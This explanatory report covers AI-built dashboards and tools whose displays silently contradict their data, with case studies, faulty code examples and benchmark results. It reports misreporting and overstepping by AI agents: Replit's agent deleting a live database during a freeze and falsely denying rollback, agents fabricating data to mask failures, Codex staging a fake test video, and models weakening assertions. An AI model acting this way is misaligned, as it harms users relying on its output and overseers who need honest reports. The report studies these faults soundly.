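# Detecting when AI-built tools display results that disagree with their data

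## What it means for a display to disagree with its data

AI models now write much of the software people use to look at data, such as dashboards, web apps and scripts that turn spreadsheets into charts. An AI-built tool can run without any error and still display a number, mark or sentence that disagrees with its own data. Software testers have dealt with wrong output for decades, but with AI-built tools, often nobody has read the code.

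A well-documented case comes from Chart Chat, a monthly online show about data visualisation. For the episode of 30 April 2026, its four hosts each redesigned the same published chart, which compared the numbers of active workers and retirees in the United States. Chart Chat had announced it as a chart of public pension data. One host, Steve, made his version with Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human intervention). His handsome dashboard had one line for workers, one for retirees, and some large headline figures. One of these was the "peak worker surplus", the widest margin by which workers outnumbered retirees, which the dashboard dated to 2008.

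Andy Cotgreave, another of the hosts, describes what happened next in *Hallucinations in AI Analytics* (2026). Cotgreave had praised the dashboard on air along with everyone else. In an open call after the show, an attendee said she still worried about hallucinations (fluent but false output from a model), and someone asked Steve whether he was sure his version had no errors. A quick check showed that the headline had the subtraction wrong, and that the surplus in 2008 was 2.4 million. The check did not catch that the headline also had the wrong year. Cotgreave noticed this only while writing up the episode, by looking at the chart, where the gap between the two lines is plainly widest in 2001, at 5.1 million.

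Claude had hard-coded the headline figures in the page's HTML instead of having the page compute them from the data. Cotgreave could not tell where the model had first gone wrong, but once the figures were on the page, they stayed in every later version of the dashboard.

In a later newsletter, *Chart makeovers... with an AI sting*, Cotgreave wondered whether the display's calming look had seduced the four specialists into missing the contradiction. It may also matter that a headline figure is text. *Striking a Balance* (2022) summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to remember the slant of a chart's title than what the chart showed. In *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026), 47 people looked briefly at 50 line charts from news sites, and the pattern they reported varied with the title's message and length. The earlier experiments fit Cotgreave's case imperfectly, because people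 did object when a title flatly contradicted its chart, as the 2008 headline did. But a participant in *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (2022) noticed that the text and chart did not match, and still concluded that the text was right and the chart was a misprint.

### The path from source to screen

Tracing one value, such as the 2001 surplus, along the path it should take helps show exactly what went wrong on Steve's dashboard.

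1. The source data, the stored records that the tool is supposed to report on, hold a count of workers and a count of retirees for each year.
2. A query picks out the two counts for each year and subtracts one from the other.
3. The program keeps the results in memory or storage while it runs. These are its program state.
4. Drawing code turns the results into a chart: the height of a line at 2001, the labels along an axis.
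5. A written summary makes a statement about them, such as a headline figure or a caption naming the peak year.

A displayed value is anything the user sees at the last two points on the path. Any two points on the path disagree when the value at one is not what the steps between them should produce from the value at the other. Rounding to the nearest hundred thousand is not a disagreement, because readers expect it. The chart and the written summary both come from the program state, so they disagree when no single set of results could have produced both.

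On Steve's dashboard, the chart disagreed with the summary headline. As far as anyone has found, the chart's lines were right. The headline was never derived from the data, so redrawing the chart could not correct it.

The error can also be in the query. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent for data analysis that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without a rule for pairing the rows, so each row in one ranking was matched with all five in the other. The operation succeeded and produced a tidy 25-row table with the wrong items next to each other. A chart of that table would have accurately shown the wrong pairs.

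*Plotting via Claude* (2026) gives an example of a fault in how a chart was drawn. An analyst had apparently used Claude to score Kevin Warsh's public statements on monetary policy for hawkishness and plot the scores by date. The dates were irregular, with a gap of several years in the middle, but the chart spaced the points evenly. Claude had apparently treated entries such as "2006-10" as category names, like "apples", instead of dates. Checking the dates and scores behind the chart would not have revealed the spacing error.

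Anyone looking at the screen can spot a contradiction between a chart and its headline without access to the data. But a chart and a headline that agree may both be wrong. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows with a match in both tables, and silently dropped one year. Every chart, total and sentence built on that result would have agreed with every other, and only a comparison with the original files would have revealed the missing year.

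### Contradiction, bad data and misleading design

A display can also follow its data at every step and still leave the reader with a false belief. The most useful term for this is "visualization mirage", which *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) defines as a visualization that appears, on a cursory reading, to support some message from the data, when a closer look at the chart, its data or the analysis would invalidate that support or cast serious doubt on it.

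Their main example uses a public dataset of country statistics for 2000 to 2012. An analyst wants the trend in global energy use and plots the sum over all countries for each year. The line falls sharply in 2012 because the dataset has far fewer records for that year, but the fall could be mistaken for a worldwide turn to sustainability. The analyst notices the missing records and switches to the mean, which should be less sensitive to them. Now the line rises sharply in 2012. This is also misleading, because the only countries with a 2012 value are members of the OECD, mostly rich states that use more energy than other countries in every year of the data.

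Neither chart contradicts its data in the sense defined above. The stored values for 2012 do have a lower total and a higher mean. Anyone who recomputed either line from the source data would get a match and might well approve the chart. The fault is that the data are unevenly incomplete and the chosen summary hides the gap.

The same analyst then plots energy use and life expectancy on one chart, and the two lines climb together as if closely linked. But between 2000 and 2011, life expectancy rose by 4 per cent and energy use by 30 per cent. The chart plots every point correctly, but its design is misleading. It has two vertical axes, and one starts at 55 instead of zero, which makes the two increases look similar.

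The term "mirage" therefore covers more than disagreements, and whether a display counts as a mirage depends on what the reader is trying to learn. McNutt and colleagues point out that a badly chosen scale may deceive someone judging a correlation but do no harm to someone looking for the highest value. By contrast, a headline that names the wrong peak year disagrees with the data regardless of who reads it or why.

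The problems in larger collections of faulty charts and claims also span these categories. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) annotated 700 published data-based arguments and sorted the problems into six groups: data, analysis, visual encoding, text, reasoning and interpretation. They add that real cases seldom fall into only one group. The Chart Chat episode, for example, involved a contradictory headline, and the hosts also had doubts about the pension data. Cotgreave's own entry, an animated chart also coded with Claude, came out exactly as he had pictured it but confused his colleagues, who were not used to a slope chart in which each line stands for a year.

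Distinguishing the categories matters because they call for different checks. Comparing a display with its source data can reveal a contradiction, but not a design that readers misunderstand. It also can't reveal bad data, because the display and the source will agree. This report is mainly about contradictions.

However, whether a display disagrees with its data also depends on what the display claims to show. The first energy chart is accurate if it is labeled "sum of recorded values", but if it is labeled "world energy use", the 2012 point arguably contradicts the source data, which show that most of the world is missing from that point. Labels are displayed values too, and a check that compares only the numbers won't catch a false label on a correct figure.

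### Why a crash is safer

If Claude's code for the headline figure had stopped with an error, the dashboard would have had a visible gap and Steve would have asked for a repair. Instead he got a silent failure, which is a wrong result delivered with no error message or other sign that something had gone wrong. McNutt and colleagues exclude crashes and visibly garbled charts from their definition of a mirage because a missing chart conveys no false message and a chart that looks broken makes readers wary.

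A crash also stops an error from spreading. Yan and colleagues observe that silent errors, unlike a missing file or an exception (the signal a program raises when an operation fails), may not interrupt execution, so later computations use incorrect results. An average computed from the 25-row table could go into a chart, and the chart could inform a paragraph of advice. The advice would then be several steps removed from the faulty merge, with nothing in between to show where the error occurred.

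For a tool whose job is to report figures, crashing is usually better than displaying a wrong number. People cannot use the tool while it is down, but a user who sees an error message at least knows not to act on its figures. *AIRA* (2026) argues that AI-generated code tends to suppress errors and keep running instead, which the next section discusses as a cause of disagreement.

### What a tester needs in order to notice

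A crash is easy to recognise as a fault, even without knowing what the program should have produced. In *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) class crashes and hangs as "implicit oracles", which require no specification, and note that these oracles can miss silent faults in a program's meaning.

In software testing, an oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To check that result, the tester needs to know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty that, for most real programs, nobody has the correct answers ready and working them out by hand takes a lot of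 work.

Catching a wrong display can depend on an informal oracle, such as the viewer's expectation of how the data should look. Cotgreave recalls an older mistake by ChatGPT 4, which drew a line chart of sales with the months in alphabetical order and then hid the error by labelling the axis 1 to 12. He caught it only because the dataset was fake and he knew that sales should rise. With real figures he would have had no such expectation, and the jagged line would have looked like real variation in sales.

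For an AI-built tool that reports on stored records, the natural oracle is a second calculation from the source data, made independently of the tool. An easier but weak substitute is to take the code's present behaviour as the standard. Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle catches later changes but not a bug that is already there. For example, a test written from Steve's dashboard would have recorded 2008 as the expected peak, and would have failed once somebody corrected the error.

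The other substitute is repetition, on the theory that a model that gives the same answer every time is probably right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined software repairs by four models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4, each of which attempted every task five times. When a model failed silently, its wrong repairs were nearly identical across attempts because it misread the task the same way each time. Different models also often failed on the same tasks. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where either did. The study tested program repairs rather than dashboards, and stronger models have since appeared, but the same reasoning applies to dashboards. Agreement between answers is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they could have been wrong independently.

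### Vibe coding and the missing reader

In ordinary programming, whoever wrote or reviewed the code might also notice the disagreement. Vibe coding removes that check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in a February 2025 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes at length. Karpathy described accepting every change the model proposed and wrote, "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff is a listing of what changed in the code). *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice by how people validate the result, which is by running the program rather than reading its code.

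People use the term "vibe coding" more loosely than that. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found the term applied to practices ranging from no review to structured testing with human reviewers. In 2025, Willison excluded any code that a person has reviewed, tested and understood, regardless of who or what typed it. By May 2026, he reported with some discomfort that vibe coding and agentic engineering were converging in his own work (*Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*).

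This way of working tends to miss silent failures because it corrects only problems that are flagged. When an error message appeared, Karpathy pasted it back to the model without comment, and that usually fixed the problem. Coding agents automate much of the same cycle. Willison describes a model writing code that tools then compile, run or test in a loop. A wrong headline figure goes uncorrected unless someone has written a test for it or happens to know the answer. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes how users without a ground truth to compare against convince themselves that the output is correct because they cannot prove otherwise.

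Sometimes the person who can spot an error sees the work late. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* that the science communicator Paul Sutter was already presenting vibe-coded work to colleagues when one of them pointed out that it was wrong.

Reading the code doesn't guarantee that a developer will notice the problem either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* remarks that AI-generated code encourages developers to skim. But anyone who opened the HTML of Steve's dashboard to see how it determined the peak year would have easily found a hard-coded number instead of a calculation.

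## How the disagreement gets into AI-written software

The hard-coded headline on Steve's dashboard was an unusually simple fault because the whole mistake was in one line of HTML. In most other cases, each part of the program looks reasonable on its own, and the fault is in how the parts connect.

### Numbers that never came from the data

A hard-coded value in a web page can be as short as this:

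```html
<p>Peak worker surplus: 2008</p>
```

If the page computed the year, the paragraph would start out empty and the program would fill it in after reading the data. The computed and typed versions look identical on screen. The typed figure can be correct at first, if the model worked it out properly, and then become wrong when somebody loads next month's spreadsheet.

A model can also introduce errors when it retypes data. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined a deployed flight-search agent that repeats tables of search results in its answers. The agent gave 1,275 such answers with results in its context (the text a model can draw on), and 25 of them altered a real table. In one, flight BR62 became BR68. In others, legs of a connecting journey disappeared or appeared in the wrong itinerary. This agent wrote answers rather than code, but a coding agent that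 copies figures from a dataset into a page could make the same mistakes.

Readers can also mistake a typed-in number for a measurement. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, that compared environmental and hereditary explanations in two historical texts. Its code listed 21 features of the texts, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the agent had simply assigned. The agent's report then described a separate check on those scores, a catalogue of 30 items from one text and 14 from the other. The code contained no such catalogue and calculated neither count. An AI model that graded the report gave it full marks.

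Placeholder data are invented data that make a tool look complete, or keep it running when the real data are missing. They have an innocent use, since anyone designing a page wants to see it with something in it before the database is ready. The trouble starts when the sample stays in the code as a fallback:

```js
let sales = SAMPLE_SALES;
try {
  sales = await fetchSales();
} catch (err) {
  console.log(err);
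}
drawChart(sales);
```

If `fetchSales` fails, the program writes the error to a log that few users open and draws the chart from sample figures, so the user sees an ordinary chart. The chart is correct on days when the database responds, so a check on one of those days would miss the problem.

The flight-search agent did something similar, even though its code had no fallback. In five answers it produced small tables of invented flights, with flight numbers such as UA123 and JL789, because it had never received the table it needed. In one run, an automatic check had marked the search as ready to start, but the search never ran, and the agent listed flights anyway. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, the agent invented a whole table only when it had not received the real one.

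### Errors that the code hides

The `try` and `catch` above (`try` and `except` in Python) let a program deal with an error without stopping. All serious software needs them. What matters is what the program does after it catches the error:

```python
def count_overdue():
    try:
        return len(find_overdue_invoices())
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

A dashboard built on this function shows zero overdue invoices both when there are none and when it can't access the invoices. The user can't tell which is the case, and most users hope to see zero.

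*AIRA* gives an example in which a function tries to save data, logs a warning if the attempt fails, and returns the status "ok" either way. If the save failed, a page that relied on this status would still display a message that the record had been saved.

The same fault can affect a system's own error checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose automatic audit marked a check "fail" if it failed and "error" if it crashed. The summary counted only the failures, so the audit printed "all invariants hold" even though checks had crashed (an invariant is a condition that should always be true). Later, the code for 67 checks was stored under a different field name from the one the audit read, so for months the audit ran 67 empty checks and passed them all. The problem was found only when someone deliberately broke the condition that a new check was meant to test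 and the check still passed.

### Repairs that remove only the error message

A program that stops properly may no longer do so after someone asks a model to fix it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a developer who suspected that another project had copied their code. The developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code in two repositories, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a detailed bug report and a long rewrite.

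The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect now found nothing, and its unit tests, which check small pieces of the program, were failing. The original function had been correct. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. macOS treats such names as the same by default, which caused an error in Git, the program that manages the repositories, and Vendetect had correctly passed that error on. Someone without the unit tests could easily have read the empty output as proof that nobody had copied anything.

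Jamie Twiss published a small test of this behaviour in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. Twiss gave several models a script that failed because it used a column missing from the dataset, and asked them to fix the error and return completed code only, without commentary. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so Twiss wanted a refusal, or at least code that would help find the problem. GPT-4 gave a useful answer in all ten runs. In three of them it ignored the instruction to return only code and explained that the column was probably missing. GPT-5 instead substituted the row index, which is just each row's position in the table. In a sales script, the equivalent would be:

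```python
df["price_with_fee"] = df["price"] + 1   # stops: no column "price"
df["price_with_fee"] = df.index + 1      # runs: 1, 2, 3, ...
```

The second line fills the new column with row numbers, and any average or chart made from it will come out without complaint.

Twiss's test used one faulty script, a handful of runs and models that are now old. Several commenters on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion mirrored by frontpage, thought it unfair because Twiss had set an impossible task and forbidden the models to explain why it was impossible. One argued that GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly than GPT-4, so a contradictory instruction is bound to give unreliable results. Another had seen similar behavior in real work, when GPT-5.2 got rid of a failing assertion (a line that stops the program if some condition is false) by changing the condition it tested.

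The objections weaken Twiss's larger claim that coding assistants were getting worse. They matter less for anyone checking a tool, because users do give models instructions like these. Karpathy's habit of pasting in error messages without comment is fairly similar.

The closest repeat on newer models used a different task. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to make edits that depended on random values stored in other files, then removed those values. The agents could not work out the values, so the right response was to report that they were blocked. Out of eight trials each, Claude Opus did so in all eight, Claude Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 never did in eight trials, and neither did GLM-5.2 in six. Instead they produced confident, wrong edits. Haiku made up the missing file in three of its trials.

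These numbers are also small. But the agents in this experiment could report the problem, and Opus did, so Twiss's ban on commentary cannot fully explain GPT-5's behaviour.

### Messages with no action behind them

A page can announce a result that the program never produced. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, a paper mainly about a tool for checking such apps, give the example of a shopping site to which a coding agent adds a box for promotional codes. In condensed form, this is what happens when a customer clicks "Apply":

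```js
if (code === "SAVE20") {
  let total = Number(localStorage.getItem("cartTotal"));
  total = total * 0.8;
  message.innerText = "Discount applied!";
}
```

The code reads the cart total from the browser's storage, takes off 20 per cent and shows the message "Discount applied!" But it never saves or displays the discounted total, which exists only in a temporary variable and is lost when the function ends. A customer with $50 of goods sees the message next to a total of $50. Reloading the page doesn't help, because the storage still holds $50. If the agent had added only the instruction to display the new total, the fault would be harder to spot, because the page would show $40 until the customer reloaded it, and then $50 again.

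To find out what kinds of failure occur in practice, Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial vibe-coding product, each build the same four web apps: a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. They gave every system the same scripted prompts, which covered four stages for each app: a first version, an added feature, a restructuring and a changed feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected of each app before generating it, then compared the code saved after each stage with those expectations by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system, and sorted them into five categories.

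| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level correctness | The display has lost touch with the data or action it represents | Clicking a thumbnail opened a different image (all three systems) |
| Dropped constraints | A rule from an earlier stage disappears | A speaker could be in two slots, after a later prompt allowed several speakers per slot (all three) |
| Missing implied functionality | The page offers an action that has no effect | Dropping a card on the archive area did not archive it (Claude and DeepSeek) |
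| Breaking changes | A new feature or a restructuring cuts a link that used to work | Task cards stopped showing their status (all three) |
| Incomplete persistence | The app does not save its data, or saves the wrong thing | The list of speakers vanished on reloading (Lovable) |

Eleven of the 23 failures resulted from a missing or wrong link between a user's action and what the user should then see. The DeepSeek shop had a problem similar to the promo-code example, in which its VIP20 code stopped working when the cart contained a limited-edition item.

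Twelve apps are a small sample, and a count of 23 does not give a failure rate. The script also did not allow complaints between stages. A real user would soon notice that the archive area did nothing and ask for a fix. The user might miss other failures on a casual look, especially those that appear only after a reload or with an unusual cart.

### Right values, wrong items

All three image galleries saved the user's favourites by position. In code, the difference between position and identity is small:

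```js
favourites = [0, 3];                      // the first and fourth images
favourites = ["img_8841", "img_2207"];    // these two images
```

The first version, which saves favorites by position, works until the images load in a different order. Then the app marks the images that are now first and fourth, and the user sees hearts on pictures they never chose. Similarly, if a business tool stores a comment as belonging to "row 12", the comment will move to another customer when someone sorts the table.

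Charts can go wrong in a similar way when the code handles labels and values as separate lists:

```python
sales = {"North": 410, "South": 290, "East": 350}
values = sorted(sales.values())
plt.bar(list(sales), values)
```

The second line sorts the values in ascending order, perhaps because someone asked for the bars to go from shortest to tallest, but leaves the labels in their old order. The chart shows 290 for North, 350 for South and 410 for East, and all three are wrong. The total, the highest value and the lowest value are still right, so a check on those alone would pass. Checking one region's value against the source data would reveal the error.

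### Rows that vanish or count twice

Of the two faulty merges that Yan and colleagues describe, one lost rows and the other multiplied them. A single join can do both. Suppose a shop keeps orders in one table and payments in another, and a model writes this query for total sales:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.id;
```

The join produces one row for each payment. A $100 order that the customer pays in two instalments appears twice and adds $200 to the total. An order with no payments yet does not appear. Because the first error raises the total and the second lowers it, the total may look about right. The database gives no warning because the query is valid, even though it does not calculate total sales.

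A filter can also lose rows silently. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied AI agents that request data through an API (an interface between programs) and filter by a value the API does not recognise. The API returns zero rows and no error. One agent filtered by `information_security` and then by `security`, and got nothing either time because the API's term was `it`. Of 192 full runs, 94 ended on an empty response. The agents tried another value in only 11 of these, and never found the right one. Most answers included some hedging, but in 41 per cent of the silent failures the agent falsely reported that there was nothing to find, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure.

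Those agents were answering questions live. In an AI-built tool, the wrong term would be part of the code, so the dashboard would show a zero every day until somebody doubted it.

### Edits that cut a working link

People build these tools by asking for one change after another, and each change can break something that already worked. When Vir and colleagues asked for the task board to be turned into a whiteboard, all three systems kept the tasks but lost the connection between a task's status and its card. They also dropped an earlier rule that a task could not go straight from "not started" to "finished". In DeepSeek's version, a user who linked task A to task B and then A to task C ended up with a chain from A to C to B, because adding the second link silently changed the first.

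Nobody who tested only the new feature would notice such losses. The user asks for a whiteboard, sees a whiteboard and moves on.

Current models still have trouble extending their own code. In the SlopCodeBench benchmark, coding agents build on earlier work through a series of checkpoints. On the leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort setting passed the core tests at 69 per cent of checkpoints. Its "iso" score, which Orlanski defines as the share of checkpoints where the solution passes every test, was only 32 per cent. The figures do not separate broken links from features that never worked, but they suggest that a tool can do its main job after an edit and still fail in less prominent places.

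Outdated documentation can also cause these errors. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a repository in which a written standard contradicted the working code, for instance on whether to store money as whole cents. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document on every disputed point, even when the researchers reversed the contents so that the document called for the worse practice. A similar conflict could easily arise in a reporting tool. If an old note says a column is in dollars, but the existing charts correctly treat it as cents, an agent that follows the note will add a chart with figures a hundred times too large.

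### False reports from the agent

Someone who doesn't read code depends heavily on what the agent reports about its own work. That report can be wrong in the same way a dashboard can.

The best-known case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nothing in the running system was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

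Lemkin's other complaints got less attention than the deletion but are more relevant here. According to NDTV, he alleged that the agent had kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. it-daily's *Thousands of data records deleted* quotes him as saying of a user database, "No one in this database of 4,000 people existed". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced safeguards, including a strict separation between test and live databases. The account of the invented data comes from Lemkin alone.

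Huxiu's *AI Agent掩盖错误风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a later case, taken from a user's published record from February 2026 of an agent called CoFounderGPT. The agent repeatedly reported that it had repaired a dashboard's feed when it had not, and generated false data to make the feed look repaired. Because the display matched the false report, checking the dashboard would only have strengthened the belief that the feed was fixed.

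Asking for proof does not always help either. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu recalls asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu found the video convincing, but the bug did not behave as shown when Luu tried the steps by hand. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that staged the failure.

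### Why models write code like this

*AIRA* proposes that the problem comes from training. Developers train AI models partly on human ratings, and raters probably mark down a program they see crash more than one that runs but gives a slightly wrong answer. Over many rounds, a model would learn to write code that avoids visible failure. William Parris, who wrote the paper, calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis.

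The hypothesis has two parts, and the evidence for them is very unequal. The first is that AI-written code hides failure more often than human code. Parris ran an automatic scanner over 955 files from code changes by AI agents and 955 human-written files, matched by programming language and size. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. The largest gap was in error handling, with 263 flags in the AI code and 185 in the human code. Scattered fallbacks, a category close to the placeholder example above, were almost equally common, with 33 in the AI code and 35 in the human code.

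That is reasonable evidence for a difference in how the code treats errors. But Parris built the scanner to look for what the hypothesis predicts, and some of the suspicious patterns it flags may be harmless. Parris also did not match the software by purpose, and programs that deal with networks and databases need more error handling than others. In an earlier comparison, with 300 files on each side, Parris found almost no difference for Python, but the larger one showed more than twice as many serious problems in the AI's Python code. The size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on which files are compared.

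*AIRA* does not test the second part, that human ratings cause the difference. Parris proposes testing it in future work by giving a model the same coding tasks before and after its training on human feedback.

Twiss offered a related explanation, that assistants learn from whether users accept their code. Twiss argued that as more inexperienced programmers began using the assistants, users accepted more code that merely ran, and the models learned to produce more of it. In the discussion on frontpage, commenters replied that a change in one small test could have many causes, and that developers can choose what they train on. One commenter claimed that some projects that collect human feedback for training reject any answer containing a refusal, and would also reject code that fails to run to completion. If that is right, it would push models towards code that merely runs much more directly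 than the habits of inexperienced users would, but the commenter was pseudonymous and gave no evidence.

Some faults can be explained without a theory about approval. Trail of Bits attributes its broken repair to missing context: recursion often causes crashes in Python, and Claude missed or discounted the limits on this function's inputs. The experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues also show how much missing information matters. For each value they removed, an agent failed the four tests that depended on it and, in the typical trial, no others. When the values were available, the same agents passed every test.

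Opus reported the problem every time and GPT-5 never did, although both lacked the same values, so missing information cannot explain the difference. The two ran in different software, Claude Code and Codex CLI, which could explain some of it. But all four Claude models ran in Claude Code, and they ranged from one report in eight trials to eight. Something about the models themselves must therefore matter, most likely their training, though the experiment cannot show which part of it.

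The agents' own explanations are poor evidence. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it replied that it had panicked, and Huxiu reports that CoFounderGPT said it had produced false data to keep the user from getting upset. The second answer closely fits the approval theory, but both answers are text that a model generated on request after the event, and neither agent had reliably described what it had done.

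## How often AI-written charts and analyses are wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Most data analysis benchmarks count how many answers an AI model gets right, so a crash and a plausible wrong figure both score zero. Yan and colleagues reviewed the runs where one agent scored zero to see how each had failed.

The agent was DS-STAR, which examines the data files, writes code to analyse them and repeatedly checks its work before answering. It ran on a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Some were questions about financial data, some involved cleaning or charting data, and some required finding the right files in a large mixed collection.

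DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. On 405 of those, it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks, so 41.8 per cent of the 970 results it did deliver were wrong without any warning, even though the agent had already checked its own work.

The researchers gave each silent error one main category:

- wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong source or rows
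- wrong transformation, such as a faulty merge
- wrong calculation
- wrong output, such as an answer in the wrong form
- fabricated or unsupported data

Scope and selection errors affected 17.6 per cent of deliveries and transformation errors 12.4 per cent. Together they make up about seven in ten of the silent errors. All the arithmetic after either kind of error can be correct, so someone who only checks the sums will miss the error.

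The 41.8 per cent is a minimum, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero and so left out partly wrong answers that earned some credit. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business analysis, suggests that answers earning only partial credit can be common. On its 615 questions, Claude Fable 5 averaged 88.0 per cent with partial credit but 50.9 per cent when only complete answers counted. Scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 dropped by similar amounts.

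People also get these tasks wrong. Human experts scored 0.768 out of 1 on KramaBench, the benchmark with the mixed file collections. DS-STAR scored 0.484 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.530 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues built to catch such errors, scored 0.738 with Luna.

### Tools that go wrong after the first day

*ArrivalBench* (2026) covers some of the newest models whose rates of silent failure have been measured. It tests data pipelines, the code that processes new records as they come in. A pipeline can be correct when it is built and then go wrong when records arrive late, twice or out of order. The benchmark's grader separates wrong answers from crashes.

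When the prompt did not warn that data might arrive late, twice or out of order, or be replayed, GPT-5.6 Sol's pipelines failed silently 7.0 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5's 16.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's 48.2 per cent. After the researchers added a one-paragraph warning, the rate fell to zero for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, although the sample was small enough that the true rate could still be as high as 7.5 per cent.

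The weaker models gained less from the warning. Sonnet 5's silent failures fell to 10.5 per cent, but its failures of all kinds fell only from 51.0 to 44.0 per cent, because many of its pipelines crashed instead. For a reporting tool, crashing is still better than failing silently. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in this part of the study, still failed silently 35.1 per cent of the time.

The paragraph takes little effort to include in any request for a tool that will receive new data. But it lists the exact hazards that the benchmark tests, and users cannot warn the model about hazards they have not thought of.

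### Where charts go wrong

*DeepChart* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separately measured errors in extracting numbers from documents, calculating the values to plot, and drawing the chart. Its 1,482 tasks use scientific papers, company filings and market reports. Experts prepared the correct source numbers, calculated values and chart for each task.

The first two stages have a score from 0 to 1, which is high only if the model finds most of the right numbers and adds few wrong ones. For the drawing, an AI model looks at the chart and answers yes-or-no questions about whether it follows the instructions, matches data to the right visual elements and is well presented. These are the results for Claude 4.5 Opus:

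| Material supplied | Produced a chart | Source numbers | Calculated values | Visual checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from scientific papers | 77% | 0.79 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Relevant tables from company filings | 89% | 0.40 | 0.18 | 57% |
| Complete company filings (50 tasks) | 100% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 38% |
| Market reports, as page images | 96% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 70% |

With complete filings, Claude produced a chart every time but found few of the right numbers. With the scientific papers, it found most of the numbers but usually failed to calculate the right values from them. Its charts from the market reports looked best, but most of the numbers behind them did not match the experts'.

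The scores are rough, and they don't measure the share of charts that are wrong. The matching ignores labels, so a correct figure attached to the wrong company still counts as correct. The scores may also understate how well the models extracted data. In the market reports, calculated values score higher than the source numbers they depend on, perhaps because the models left out some of the inputs they used.

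The extraction scores are the least relevant to someone checking a dashboard, because most dashboards read from a database or spreadsheet instead of a 200-page report. Calculation and drawing errors apply more directly. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 prepared numbers and asked it only to draw them in HTML, it produced a chart 98 per cent of the time but passed only 57 per cent of the visual checks.

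Stronger models make different kinds of drawing errors from weaker ones. *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,896 tasks based on real datasets. In most tasks, the model had to recreate a complex chart from its image, with or without the raw data. A panel of AI judges gave each chart up to two points on each of eight criteria, and code that did not run scored zero. The panel agreed closely with human experts on 600 sampled tasks. When the model had the raw data, a program also compared how its code and the reference code handled the data.

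The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, averaged 8.2 out of 16, and GPT-5.1 averaged 5.4. The weaker, open models often wrote code that crashed or drew overlapping panels, which anyone would notice. Code from Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 ran more often, although GPT-5.1's still failed to run on about 30 per cent of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that these stronger models failed mainly in data mapping, where the chart has the right structure but a series is attached to the wrong axis or a visual feature does not match the request. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to see.

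In the remaining 864 tasks, the models had to correct a faulty chart over several turns. They often made the requested change but broke something that had been correct, as with the whiteboard in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues call this "regressive editing".

### Questions that ordinary users ask

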